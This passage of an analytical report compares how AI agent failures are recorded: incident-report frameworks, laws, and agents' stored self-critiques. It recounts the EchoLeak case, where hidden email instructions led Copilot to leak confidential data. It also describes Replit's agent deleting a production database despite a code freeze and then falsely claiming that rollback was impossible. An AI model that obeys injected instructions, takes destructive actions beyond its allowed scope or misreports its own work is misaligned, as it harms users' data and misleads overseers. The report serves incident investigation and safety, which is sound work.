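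- Decision-making: it builds its own form for card details, although Stripe's ready-made one is safer.
- Action execution: it writes the right feature but leaves out the handling of errors.

The florist's case has causes from all three groups. The agent's mistake about shared email addresses is an error of understanding. The 50-line limit is a system factor, and the florist's short instruction and overly broad key are contextual factors.

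Some causes fit two groups. For example, the reward that a developer sets in training is part of the system, but it also encodes the goal of a task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to choose the group that best points to a fix. That is sensible for a single investigation, but different coders may choose different groups for the same cause, as happens with HFACS. Ezell and colleagues do not measure how often analysts using their scheme agree.

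### Which evidence reveals which cause

The table below condenses the one in which Ezell and colleagues match each kind of information to the causes it can reveal.

| Information | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | No | No |
| User's prompts | No | Yes | No |
| Outside information, such as web pages | No | Yes | No |
| Logs of the scaffolding's components | Yes | No | No |
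| Reasoning traces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model's responses and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Times, identifiers and locations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation, change logs and artefacts such as code | Yes | No | No |
| Settings and version, for rerunning the failure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access to the model, for rerunning the failure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool details: version, permissions, state, errors | No | Yes | No |

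Very little of this evidence is relevant to cognitive errors. Unless they rerun the agent, investigators must rely on the reasoning trace, the model's outputs and actions, and the timestamps and identifiers that show their order. Outsiders usually have only some of the outputs. The trace is the most informative of these sources, but it does not always show the reasoning that produced the action.

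The table rates each item alone, but many causes appear only when an investigator compares two items. A user's prompt isn't enough to reveal a misunderstanding, but the investigator can't recognise one without it. The florist's 50-line limit likewise shows up only when the investigator compares the scaffolding's log with the model's. Times and identifiers matter for every group of causes because they let the investigator match the two entries.

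A rerun needs the exact version of the model and its settings, including the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, and the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of chance choices. Suppose the software firm runs the florist's job 100 times with her earlier request missing from memory, and the agent deletes without asking in 70 runs. With the request restored, it does so in 10. Comparing the two results shows how much the memory loss contributed, which the firm could not learn from one log.

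The usefulness of a rerun depends on how closely it matches the original conditions. The web page an agent read may have changed, or the developer may have withdrawn the model. Ezell and colleagues suggest that a severe incident could justify giving investigators access to the scaffolding code and the inner workings of the model, either on the developer's premises or through a special interface.

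### What the report includes and what the developer keeps

Much of this evidence is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues propose two levels of disclosure. The incident report would contain the parts of the activity log relevant to the failure, with sensitive details removed. It would name the exact model and system version, link to any public documentation, and give the settings needed for a rerun. For each tool, it would list the version, the actions the tool allows, the services it reaches, its usage instructions, the credentials it requires and the user data it collects. If those details come from a public web page, the report should link to an archived copy from the time of the incident, because the page may change.

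The developer or deployer would keep the rest and hand it over if investigators asked. This includes complete inputs and outputs for every component, the methods and data used for each model update, and a log of changes to the scaffolding. For each tool, it also includes what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before and after. In the florist's case, the earlier state would include a copy of her customer list from before the deletion, which could also have been used to restore the list.

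Some facts won't appear in any log. For example, a browser agent's log may consist of screenshots, which won't show that the user accepted a data-collection policy the week before. Users may also be the only people who know which permissions they granted or which software they had installed. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers ask users to volunteer these details, as makers of ordinary software do after a crash.

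Both levels depend on someone asking for the data. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues found no secure, standard system for sharing detailed incident data between organisations and warned that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse such data. Complete logs are of little use to a florist who can't demand them and has no investigator to do so for her.

### EchoLeak from the public facts

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a user's email and documents. In 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs showed that an attacker could exploit it by sending the user an email with hidden instructions. When Copilot took in the email, it followed the instructions and revealed confidential data, without the user having to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it, and it is listed in the CVE register as CVE-2025-32711.

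Ezell and colleagues use the case to test how much of an incident public information can explain. It shows that an outsider could put text in an inbox Copilot read, which was the main contextual factor. It also shows that the scaffolding failed twice, since it neither filtered the malicious input nor stopped confidential data from going out. But the scaffolding's design is not public, so outside investigators can't tell whether a filter was missing, badly designed or switched off.

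The public facts allow two explanations of the cognitive error. Copilot's model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Clearer labels on untrusted text might fix the first problem but would do little for the second, which would require changes to the model's training or a firm limit on what it can send. A patch that blocks the researchers' email would appear to work equally well in either case.

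To decide between them, Ezell and colleagues would want the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces. They would also want documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the patch, so that investigators could judge how much risk remains. The reasoning traces might still not settle the question, for the reason already given, but the prompts and the documentation would at least narrow down what the scaffolding did.

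### Incidents that depend on who gave the instruction

In October 2026, three US agencies published a proposal for companies that train and test highly capable agents. The document is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), and following it is voluntary. (The NSA is the National Security Agency. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for artificial intelligence generally. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order told agencies to use it in official communications.)

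The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures that define the task's scope or keep it under human oversight. A near miss is an event that had a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, while in a control incident an AI system is the source. An agent that breaks into another company's server causes both. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or operates machinery without permission may cause only a control incident.

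The US definition, unlike the OECD's, does not require harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, describes a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. Investigators found no resulting harm. Those 10 runs could be control incidents under the US definition if the actions were significant enough, but they would be hazards at most under the OECD's. The agencies leave severity scoring to future work, so "significant" has no agreed threshold yet.

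"Uninstructed" is harder to apply. The agencies use it for actions that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed. In a footnote, they treat as instructed any action that results from a prompt injection or a backdoor, a hidden way to misbehave that somebody deliberately built into the model. Such actions are therefore not the primary cause of a control incident, and EchoLeak would fall outside the definition.

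An investigator therefore has to judge the cause before classifying the event. Suppose an agent emails a customer list to a stranger. This is a control incident if the agent picked the recipient without being instructed to, but not if it followed hidden instructions on a web page. Telling the two apart requires the full text the agent took in, which may take weeks to collect or may already be gone. Failing to find hidden instructions does not prove that there were none. A company may also prefer to describe itself as the victim of an attack rather than the source of an incident, which gives it a reason to suspect hidden instructions.

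Other cases are mixed, as when an injected instruction tells an agent to fetch one file and the agent copies the whole folder. The florist's case has no attacker but is also unclear. She told the agent to clean up the duplicates, which sounds like an instruction to delete them, but she had earlier asked to see a list first. A record therefore needs the instructions word for word, including any that the scaffolding dropped.

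The two kinds of event need different remedies, so there is good reason to separate them. A company can screen out malicious text to prevent injections, but that won't stop an agent that oversteps without one. Injections also already have a place in cybersecurity reports. The problem is using the cause to decide whether the form applies at all. A safer design would record every crossed boundary in neutral terms and put the cause in a separate field, with the values "instructed", "uninstructed" and "unknown", which investigators could revise. The fields that Eurasia Review proposes for near misses would allow this. They cover the assignment, the boundary crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects, and a reporter can fill in all five before anyone knows the cause.

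### Evidence, checks and the after-action report

The agencies want companies to preserve more than the log of what an agent did. A summary by lawyers in the National Law Review lists the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), intermediate versions from training, the test environment, network logs, and logs from the sandbox (the closed space where an agent is supposed to stay). The list also includes rejected actions and tool calls. If an agent is blocked nine times before it finds a way through, a log of only successful actions would omit nine useful entries.

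Companies should also keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that are complete enough to reconstruct trajectories, tool calls and reasoning traces. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they need to preserve weights and environments only as far as the investigation requires. This limit keeps costs down, but someone has to decide early what the investigation will need.

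People should verify the key facts, and models from outside the failed model's family should cross-check them. The National Law Review does not give the reason, but a model from the same developer may share the failed model's weaknesses and overlook the same things. Using another developer's model reduces this risk, but the two models are not fully independent because developers train on much of the same public text. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate measurements. Investigators should also examine similar agents, which may have taken part in the failure or have the same faulty controls.

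Before restarting, the company should verify that its strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the trajectory. It should then write an after-action report and document the decision to resume and the risk it has accepted. A successful replay shows that the new control stops this sequence of actions, but not that the stated cause was right, because a control that blocks all deletions would prevent the florist's loss whatever had caused it.

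The agencies also say that companies should send timelines and transcripts to the people handling the incident at affected organisations, and pass on lessons to others in the supply chain. Voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA should focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and why they happened, not only on which systems it compromised. Such reports would cover causes in more detail than the core of a VERIS record does. Companies should also share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

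### The logs that agents don't write

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder and chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga argues that the agencies wrote the Key Practices for the laboratories and neglected the organisations that the laboratories' agents reach. By his count, about half of the roughly 30 cases that four laboratories disclosed between July and October 2026 affected an outside party.

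His main point about records is that the practices call for monitoring the model, the scaffolding, the host computer and the network, but do not name the identity layer, meaning the accounts, permissions and access tokens through which an agent enters other people's systems. The receiving system, not the agent, writes that layer's logs. He would treat those logs as evidence and an agent's account of itself as a claim.

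Mitiga has a commercial interest in companies paying more attention to such logs. The complaint about victims is overstated in one respect, because the practices tell laboratories to notify the parties whose systems their agents compromised and to set up channels for outside reports. But the agencies give victims little guidance on what to record themselves. The point about independent evidence holds whoever makes it, and is the reason aviation investigators use flight recorders as well as interviews.

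Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* calls for similar fields, including the agent's owner, the identity it used and the permissions in force when it acted. It also says that separate software, not the model, should record why the system allowed each action. In the florist's case, such a record would show that her key allowed deletion and that no rule required her approval. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to catalogue these identities and keys before an incident, because they will not have time during one.

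NIST's Internal Report 8621 summarises a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the report on 2 November. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants recommended common formats for documenting incidents, better preservation of evidence and stronger control over the accounts that agents use. They also wanted logs that capture an AI system's reasoning, which ordinary security tools miss, and noted that the system's varying outputs make an incident hard to reproduce.

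The report summarises participants' views and outlines further work, so it does not settle what a record should contain. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST may split a new version of SP 800-61 into a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a Part B on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It may also extend its guidance on logs to cover events in a model's life cycle and forensic evidence. If NIST publishes both parts, an investigator who cannot yet tell an injection from a malfunction will need a way to move a record from one part to the other.

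### What the OECD and the law require

The OECD's common reporting framework, by Perset and colleagues, has 29 criteria, only some of them mandatory. They cover the basic facts of the incident, the harm, the people affected, the economic sector, the data, the model and the system's task. This makes incidents comparable across countries and industries. But the fields describe the system in general terms and do not record the sequence of inputs and actions in one run. The florist could fill in much of the form herself, but the completed form would probably not include the 50-line limit.

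The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the authorities. A Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets out what the reports should contain. Ezell and colleagues, writing when the Code was in its third draft, objected that it required a root cause analysis without explaining how to do one.

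The final Code of July 2025 requires companies to report the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and their response. It keeps the root cause analysis, which has to describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. Companies must note in the report any item they do not yet have. As in aviation, they file an early notice and later a final report. The Code still prescribes no method for finding the root cause, so two companies could meet the requirement with analyses of very different depth.

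The Act also has rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, though the rules do not apply yet. As adopted in 2024, they require providers to keep automatic logs for at least six months. They also require a provider to tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of an incident's causes. This rule is useful for agents because a developer's first instinct after a failure may be to change the prompt, and the old prompt may be evidence.

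California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires much less. Developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, but it doesn't have to name a cause. The qualifying events are mostly deaths, injuries and catastrophes. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

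Neither law would apply to the florist's case, because her loss is too small and comes from a product built on someone else's model. For most everyday agent failures, the deployer decides what the record contains.

### Completeness against privacy

Logs that explain a failure may also contain medical questions, passwords or a company's unreleased plans. Removing these details can also remove evidence of the cause. If the software firm blacks out every email address in the florist's log, a reader can no longer see the important fact that two customers had the same one. Replacing each address with its own code, used throughout the log, would still show that the two addresses match and would hide the customers' identities from most readers, although someone who knows the shop might still recognise them.

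Trade secrets are a weaker reason for leaving information out of the store than out of the report, because a developer can show its scaffolding to an investigator under confidentiality without showing it to competitors. Everyone else must then trust a conclusion they cannot check. Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing part of the data or publishing regular summaries of trends. Either would help, but outsiders still could not check the cause of an individual incident.

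Investigators may have nothing to examine if a developer deletes its logs too soon. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. They recommend a similar arrangement for incidents, with a default period that the developer can extend. They also recommend keeping logs longer when an agent can spend money, use people's accounts or help with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem.

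Extending log retention works only if someone notices the failure before the logs are deleted. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia after one of its agents gained access to a government portal, according to TechRadar, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. Victims typically keep their logs for 90 days, so Australia would have had six days left to save the evidence, and the three companies would have been too late. The EU Code requires companies to keep incident documentation for five years, but only for incidents they have already identified.

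The hardest case is a zero-retention contract, under which the provider stores no inputs or outputs unless the law requires it. OpenAI and Anthropic offer these contracts to approved customers. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible and propose strict limits on who qualifies, mainly to reduce misuse. But the customers with the best claim to such a contract may be those with the most sensitive work, where a failure could do the most damage. A hospital with such a contract could keep its own copy of everything it sends and receives, which would preserve evidence without a second company storing patient data. The hospital would still lack the provider's internal logs and might lack the reasoning trace.

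The National Law Review notes that the Key Practices don't address legal privilege, and advises companies to run investigations and after-action reports under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. Doing so may lead to the thin or missing reports that Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found in cybersecurity. The Review also advises companies to reconcile the preservation of evidence with their privacy duties before an incident, which doesn't have this drawback.

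The two-level design of Ezell and colleagues seems the best of these compromises, provided that the company keeps the records for longer than it usually takes to discover a failure and that someone outside the company has the power to request them. Neither condition generally holds today.

In the table below, "report" means the information goes to someone outside the company, and "keep" means the company stores it for investigators. A dash means the proposal has no specific field for that information.

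| Field | Ezell and colleagues | NIST, NSA and CISA | OECD framework | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | Agreement or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date or time | Keep | Keep and report | Report | Report | Report | All five |
| What happened | Report | Report | Report | Report | Report, briefly | All five |
| Harm and victims | – | Notify victims | Report | Report | – | Three of five |
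| Model involved | Report exact version | Keep weights | Report | Report | – | Four of five |
| Prompts and other inputs | Report redacted, keep in full | Keep, share transcripts | – | Report those behind the outputs | – | Three of five |
| Reasoning trace | Keep | Keep | – | – | – | Gap in both legal schemes |
| Tool calls | Keep | Keep, with rejected calls | – | – | – | Gap in both legal schemes |
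| Identity and permission logs | Keep in part | – | – | – | – | Widest gap |
| Cause | Investigators determine it | Report an explanation | Free text | Report a root cause analysis | – | No shared method |
| Remedy | – | After-action report | Free text | Report | – | Uneven |
| Near misses | Yes, as hazards | Yes | Yes, as hazards | As patterns linked to an incident | Only some deception by a model | No shared definition |

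## How stored self-critiques differ from incident reports

Every scheme in that table produces a record for people to read. An agent that writes about its own failure is usually writing for itself to read a few seconds later, and it includes little more than it needs. The best-known method for producing and storing such self-critiques dates from 2023.

### The Reflexion loop

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, divided the work among three components. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model explains what went wrong. The actor and the self-reflection model are language models. The evaluator can be one too, or it can be a set of tests or a simple rule. The loop has five steps:

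1. The actor attempts the task and leaves a trajectory.
2. The evaluator turns the trajectory into a feedback signal, which may be as simple as "pass" or "fail".
3. After a fail, the self-reflection model receives the trajectory, the signal and any earlier critiques, and writes a new critique of a few sentences.
4. The scaffolding adds this text to a memory that usually holds one to three critiques.
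5. The environment returns to its starting state, and the actor tries again with the stored critiques in its prompt.

The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out. The model's weights never change, so erasing the stored text would erase everything the agent has learned. Developers still use the method. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that stores up to three critiques and drops the oldest when a fourth arrives.

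In one of Shinn and colleagues' examples, an agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both objects on desk 1, picked up the mug and went to desk 2. The description of desk 2 listed no lamp, but the agent wrote that it had found the lamp, then tried twice to switch it on. In its critique, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, noted that the lamp was on desk 1, and planned to go there first. The second attempt succeeded within a few steps.

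The critique omits the most obvious mistake in the log, where the agent reported a lamp on a desk that had none. It probably helped because it recorded the lamp's actual location. A successful retry is therefore good evidence that a critique was useful, but weak evidence that its diagnosis was correct.

### What the critiques added

Reflexion became well known for its result on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. A GPT-4 agent using Reflexion solved 91.0 per cent of them, compared with 80.1 per cent for GPT-4 answering once. These figures are now dated, but the supporting experiments still help to show what a critique contributes.

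In one experiment, Shinn and colleagues compared a critique with a raw log. Agents answered 100 Wikipedia-based questions from HotPotQA and retried the ones they got wrong. Some agents received only their previous trajectory, while others also received a critique of it. Adding the critique raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than the trajectory alone. The gains from Reflexion on these questions are unlikely to be due to chance, because agents that retried without any memory of the first attempt solved none of the questions they had missed. But the feedback came from comparing each answer with the correct one, which an agent at work rarely has.

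The feedback signal mattered as much as the critique in a test on 50 hard Rust programming problems. For code, the agent writes and runs its own tests before deciding whether to revise.

| Setup | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 answering once | 60% |
| Tests, no critique | 60% |
| Critique, no tests | 52% |
| Tests and critique | 68% |

Shinn and colleagues suggest that without tests the agent could not tell when its code was already correct, so it kept making harmful changes. The pattern makes sense, but the 8-point difference amounts to only four of the 50 problems.

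Some failures produce no critique, because the agent writes one only if the evaluator detects a failure. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3 per cent of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4 per cent on HumanEval. GPT-4 scored 77.1 per cent on MBPP with Reflexion and 80.1 per cent without it. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent was not improving and its critiques were not helpful. A much weaker model, starchat-beta, solved 26 per cent of HumanEval problems with or without Reflexion.

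### ExpeL and rules shared across tasks

A Reflexion critique is written for a single task. For example, a note that the lamp is on desk 1 is useless in another room. In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) wanted lessons that would carry over to tasks the agent had never attempted.

Their agent first works through a set of training tasks, using Reflexion to retry the ones it fails, and stores every trajectory. A language model then compares a failed attempt with a successful attempt at the same task, or looks for common habits in a batch of successes from different tasks. It keeps a list of general rules and can add, edit, upvote or downvote them. A new rule starts with a score of two. Edits and upvotes raise the score, downvotes lower it, and a rule is removed when its score reaches zero. On a new task, the agent gets one attempt, with the full list of rules and the most similar successful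 trajectories in its prompt.

The critiques help the agent collect successes to compare with its failures, but ExpeL does not draw its rules from them. When Zhao and colleagues tried including them as a source, the rules got worse. On HotPotQA, the agent succeeded on 28 per cent of questions without ExpeL, 39 per cent with it, and only 29 per cent when the critiques were included. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the critiques sometimes contained invented details that misled the model writing the rules, though they did not test this. With rules that people wrote after studying its mistakes, the agent succeeded on 32 per cent, so having written advice does not fully explain the gain from learning from trajectories.

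ExpeL's rules resemble incident reports more than Reflexion's critiques do, because each rule applies to more than one task and can lose support over time. Zhao and colleagues also point out that people can read the rules and remove harmful ones. But the instructions for writing rules forbid any mention of the trials behind them, to keep each rule general. One rule is to "consider the answer might be in the observations already made". A later reader can judge whether this sounds sensible, but can't trace it to the failures it came from or check whether those failures had another cause.

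### The two records field by field

The table below compares the kind of critique Reflexion stores with a full incident report. Many actual incident reports omit some of the fields shown.

| Field | Stored self-critique | Incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A language model, writing as the agent | Investigators, the deployer, the developer or the user |
| Independence | Little or none | From a company's own staff to a separate agency |
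| Evidence cited | None required | Logs, tests, documents and interviews |
| Timeline | At most the order of steps | Dates and times, including what happened before the run |
| System version | Absent | Product, model and settings |
| Contributing factors | Usually the agent's own choices | Also tools, permissions, instructions and management |
| Harm | The task failed | Losses, and who suffered them |
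| Detection | The feedback signal | Who noticed, how, and after how long |
| Corrective action and owner | A plan for the agent itself | Changes that a named party should make |
| Uncertainty | No set place | "Unknown" as a value, or a cause marked as probable |
| Readers | The same agent | People who were not there |
| Later correction | New text replaces old text | An amended report, or a reopened investigation |

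Some of these gaps are easy to close. A developer could have the scaffolding add the version number to each critique, or prompt the model to note any uncertainty. Other gaps arise because the model lacks information. A critique based only on the florist's trajectory would omit the cut-off warning. Even the full activity log would not show why the software firm had never tested its scaffolding on long results, so someone would have to ask the firm.

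Reflexion's critiques don't include harm because its environment resets after each failed attempt, so a failure loses little more than time. The florist's four customers did not get their flowers that morning, and this cannot be undone. Her record has to state the losses so that the firm can compensate her and judge how urgent the repair is.

Stored self-critiques also have weak procedures for correction. Newer critiques may push a false one out of memory before anyone discovers that it is false, or it may stay and mislead the agent again. ExpeL has a model review its rules by voting on them, but the model is given only new trajectories and the current rules, whereas an aviation investigator who reopens a case can also look at the old evidence.

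Self-critiques also have some advantages over incident reports. A self-critique takes one more model call and is ready before the next attempt, whereas the final report on the Alaska Airlines door plug appeared the year after the accident. It concerns the task the agent is about to retry, so no one has to work out whether the lesson applies. The next attempt also tests the critique immediately, while aviation investigators can't repeat a flight to see whether their recommendation would have prevented the accident. When an agent fails a test problem, with no harm and no one else involved, a three-sentence critique may be a sufficient record.

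### The Replit deletion, recorded three ways

The Replit case that Huang discusses shows how much the stated cause of a failure depends on the choice of record. Replit sells a service that builds software from requests in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using Replit's agent to build an application. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing in the software should change. In its own account, SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted his production database, the one the live application uses. Hackread's *Replit AI Agent Deletes SaaStr Network Data Without Permission* reports the loss of data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

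The following critique is invented. It shows what a Reflexion-style agent might have stored, using SaaStr's description of the events:

> The user had declared a code freeze and told me not to make changes. My database queries came back empty, and I ran commands that deleted live data. I should have stopped and reported the empty results. Next time, I will only read from the database during a freeze, and I will ask before running any command that could delete data.

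An agent that followed this advice would not have deleted the database. But every sentence of it is about the agent's own behaviour, and it works only if the agent follows a stored instruction after failing to follow eleven direct ones.

The agent's actual statements are known from screenshots that Lemkin posted. They were chat replies to his questions, not critiques that the scaffolding had stored for a later attempt, so they don't show how well a method like Reflexion would have worked. According to a Register article, kept in the AI Incident Database as *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the agent called the deletion "a catastrophic error of judgement" and wrote that it had violated his instructions. When Lemkin asked how severe the deletion was, the agent rated it 95 out of 100. Tom's Hardware reports that when he asked why it had happened, the agent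 replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking".

These replies contain an admission but hardly any explanation. "Panicked" describes a human state, and nobody has published evidence from inside the system that would give the word a technical meaning. SaaStr still found the word persuasive enough to use, in quotation marks, in its account of the cause.

The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed all the database versions, so a rollback to an earlier state was impossible. Lemkin wrote on 19 July that this was wrong and that the rollback had worked. A user who believed this answer might have given up on data that was still there. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either invented the answer or not known about the recovery options. An outsider can't tell which without the log and the instructions the agent had received about rollbacks.

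A useful incident record also has to draw on the company's account. In a post of 20 July reproduced by SFist (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. Developers normally work on a separate development database so that mistakes don't reach live data. SaaStr says the agent had direct access to production during development sessions, and that SaaStr had not realised it was working with a single shared database.

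The record below is assembled from these public accounts. "Unknown" marks a missing value, as it does in VERIS.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Date | User's posts of 18 July 2025; time of deletion unknown | AI Incident Database |
| System | Replit's coding agent; model and version unknown | – |
| Instructions | Code freeze, eleven warnings; full wording unknown | SaaStr |
| Action | Destructive commands after empty query results; full sequence unknown | SaaStr |
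| Harm | Data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies deleted; any permanent loss unknown | Hackread |
| Detection | Apparently by the user; delay unknown | AI Incident Database |
| Recovery | By rollback according to Lemkin, "manually" according to Fortune; unresolved | AI Incident Database, Fortune |
| Proximate cause | The destructive commands | SaaStr |
| Contributing factor: permissions | The agent could alter production data from a development session | SaaStr, SFist |
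| Contributing factor: separation | Development and production shared one database | SaaStr |
| Contributing factor: enforcement | Lemkin found no way to enforce a freeze | AI Incident Database |
| Contributing factor: user's knowledge | SaaStr did not know that the database was shared | SaaStr |
| Why the queries returned nothing | Unknown | – |
| Why the model issued the commands | Unknown; "panicked" is the agent's own word | Tom's Hardware |
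| Corrective action and owner | Replit: separate databases, better rollback, a planning-only mode | Fortune |
| Independent test of the fix | Unknown | – |
| Correction | The agent's statement that rollback was impossible was false | AI Incident Database |

The four contributing factors appear only in this record. The invented critique does not need to include them, and they are absent from the agent's reported replies. A model might have detected that it could write to the live database, and a better prompt might have led it to report this, but it had no way to determine what SaaStr believed about the setup.

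The factors also lead to a different kind of repair. Removing write access to production, like removing the florist's delete permission, prevents a repeat more reliably than a resolution to ask first. Replit chose this kind of repair. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that separate databases were available in beta. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads production data through a read-only copy.

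The evidence for the shared database is fairly strong, because the customer and the company describe the same fault even though it reflects badly on both. The evidence for what the model did is weaker, because almost all of it comes from one user's posts and no independent investigator has published an examination of the logs. Lemkin also reported that the agent broke another freeze on 20 July. This suggests that the first breach was not a single unlucky output, though the two may have happened under different conditions.

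The comparison favors the incident record because it could draw on later information. Masad's post came two days after Lemkin's first reports, so an agent writing immediately after the deletion could not have used it. But incident records involve this kind of delay, because someone has to wait for the people who know about the permissions to answer.

Set fields don't guarantee that anyone will investigate what they cover. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* lists "AI" as the main cause of the same event, a label that software assigned, and its summary mentions neither the permissions nor the shared database. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an automatically generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss". That conflicts with Lemkin's report that the rollback worked, so a reader who finds only this entry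 would misjudge the harm.

### A failure report written by a model

A recent format borrows some of the discipline of an incident report while leaving the writing to a model. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, built a system called RuHarness that improves an agent's scaffolding over several rounds. After each failed run, a language model receives the trajectory and the test results and fills in a report with these fields:

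- the goal of the task and the state in which the run ended;
- the divergence step, meaning the step at which progress stopped, with a verbatim excerpt from it;
- one failure mode from a fixed list;
- whether the failure is attributable to the agent, with a sentence of explanation;
- a specific action that the agent could have taken at that step instead.

The model must record what happened without judging the agent. It may not give vague advice such as "should have been more careful", and must write "none" if it has nothing more concrete. The verbatim excerpt improves on a Reflexion critique because anyone with the trajectory can search for the quoted words and check whether the model invented them. In the ALFWorld example, quoting the trajectory at desk 2 would have shown that no lamp was there.

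RuHarness sends the reports to other stages instead of straight back to the agent. A model reads many of them together, along with reports on successful runs, and proposes criteria for good behaviour, such as opening a full document before relying on a search result. Another stage checks which criteria separate failures from successes, and a planner changes the scaffolding to address the most informative ones. A lesson can therefore become a change in the software instead of a note that the agent might not follow. But the same underlying model runs the agent and all these stages, so the model writing the report is hardly more independent of the agent than in Reflexion.

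Chen and colleagues did not test the report format separately. In their closest experiment, they removed the whole part of the system that creates and uses the criteria. With the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the average score on unseen tasks fell from 53.7 to 45.8 per cent, close to the original agent's 44.2 per cent. The criteria evidently help, but this experiment can't establish whether the verbatim excerpt, the fault field or any other part of the report contributed.

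A second experiment kept the initial criteria and never updated them, and the score fell to 44.4 per cent, slightly lower than with no criteria. Chen and colleagues say this is because, once the scaffolding has fixed the early failures, the old criteria direct attention to problems that matter less. The full system therefore sets a criterion aside when the failure it covers stops appearing, and can bring it back if the failure returns. Reflexion has no procedure for setting aside and restoring its critiques in this way.

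The format still has no fields for much of what the Replit record needed, including the model's version, the agent's permissions, the harm, how the failure was discovered, and who should fix it. It also records only one divergence step, although a failure may depend on several conditions. The choice of step is sensitive to the prompt's wording. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), changing a definition in the prompt moved a judge's average choice from 28 to 73 per cent of the way through runs on one set of airline tasks.

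The fault field is the most likely to mislead. The instructions attribute a failure to the agent unless no available action could have changed the result. Replit's agent could have stopped and asked, so the report would attribute the deletion to the agent and list asking as the missed opportunity. Both entries would be correct, but the report would not mention the shared database. RuHarness also keeps the task environment and the tools' interfaces fixed, so it could not have made Replit's repair even if a report had called for it.

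The model also cannot mark most of its answers as unknown. The divergence step must be a whole number and the fault field must be true or false, so a model with too little evidence has to guess. A later reader cannot tell that guess from a finding unless the model mentions its doubt in the one-sentence explanation.

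## Experiments on whether self-critiques name the right cause

A retry can succeed even after a critique that misses the mistake, as in Shinn and colleagues' lamp example. To find out how often critiques are right, researchers therefore have to compare them with something known independently, such as the task the agent had to do. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) made this comparison using the public logs of the original Reflexion experiments.

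### Critiques about the wrong task

The logs cover 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, with up to 15 attempts at each by an agent running on GPT-3.5. In 50 of these environments the agent failed at least once, and so wrote at least one critique. Dixit and colleagues first looked for critiques that repeat earlier ones, using a measure they call the Reflection Repetition Rate (RRR):

$$\mathrm{RRR} = \frac{\left|\{\, r_i : i \ge 1,\ \exists\, j < i,\ \mathrm{sim}(r_i, r_j) \ge 0.85 \,\}\right|}{|M| - 1}$$

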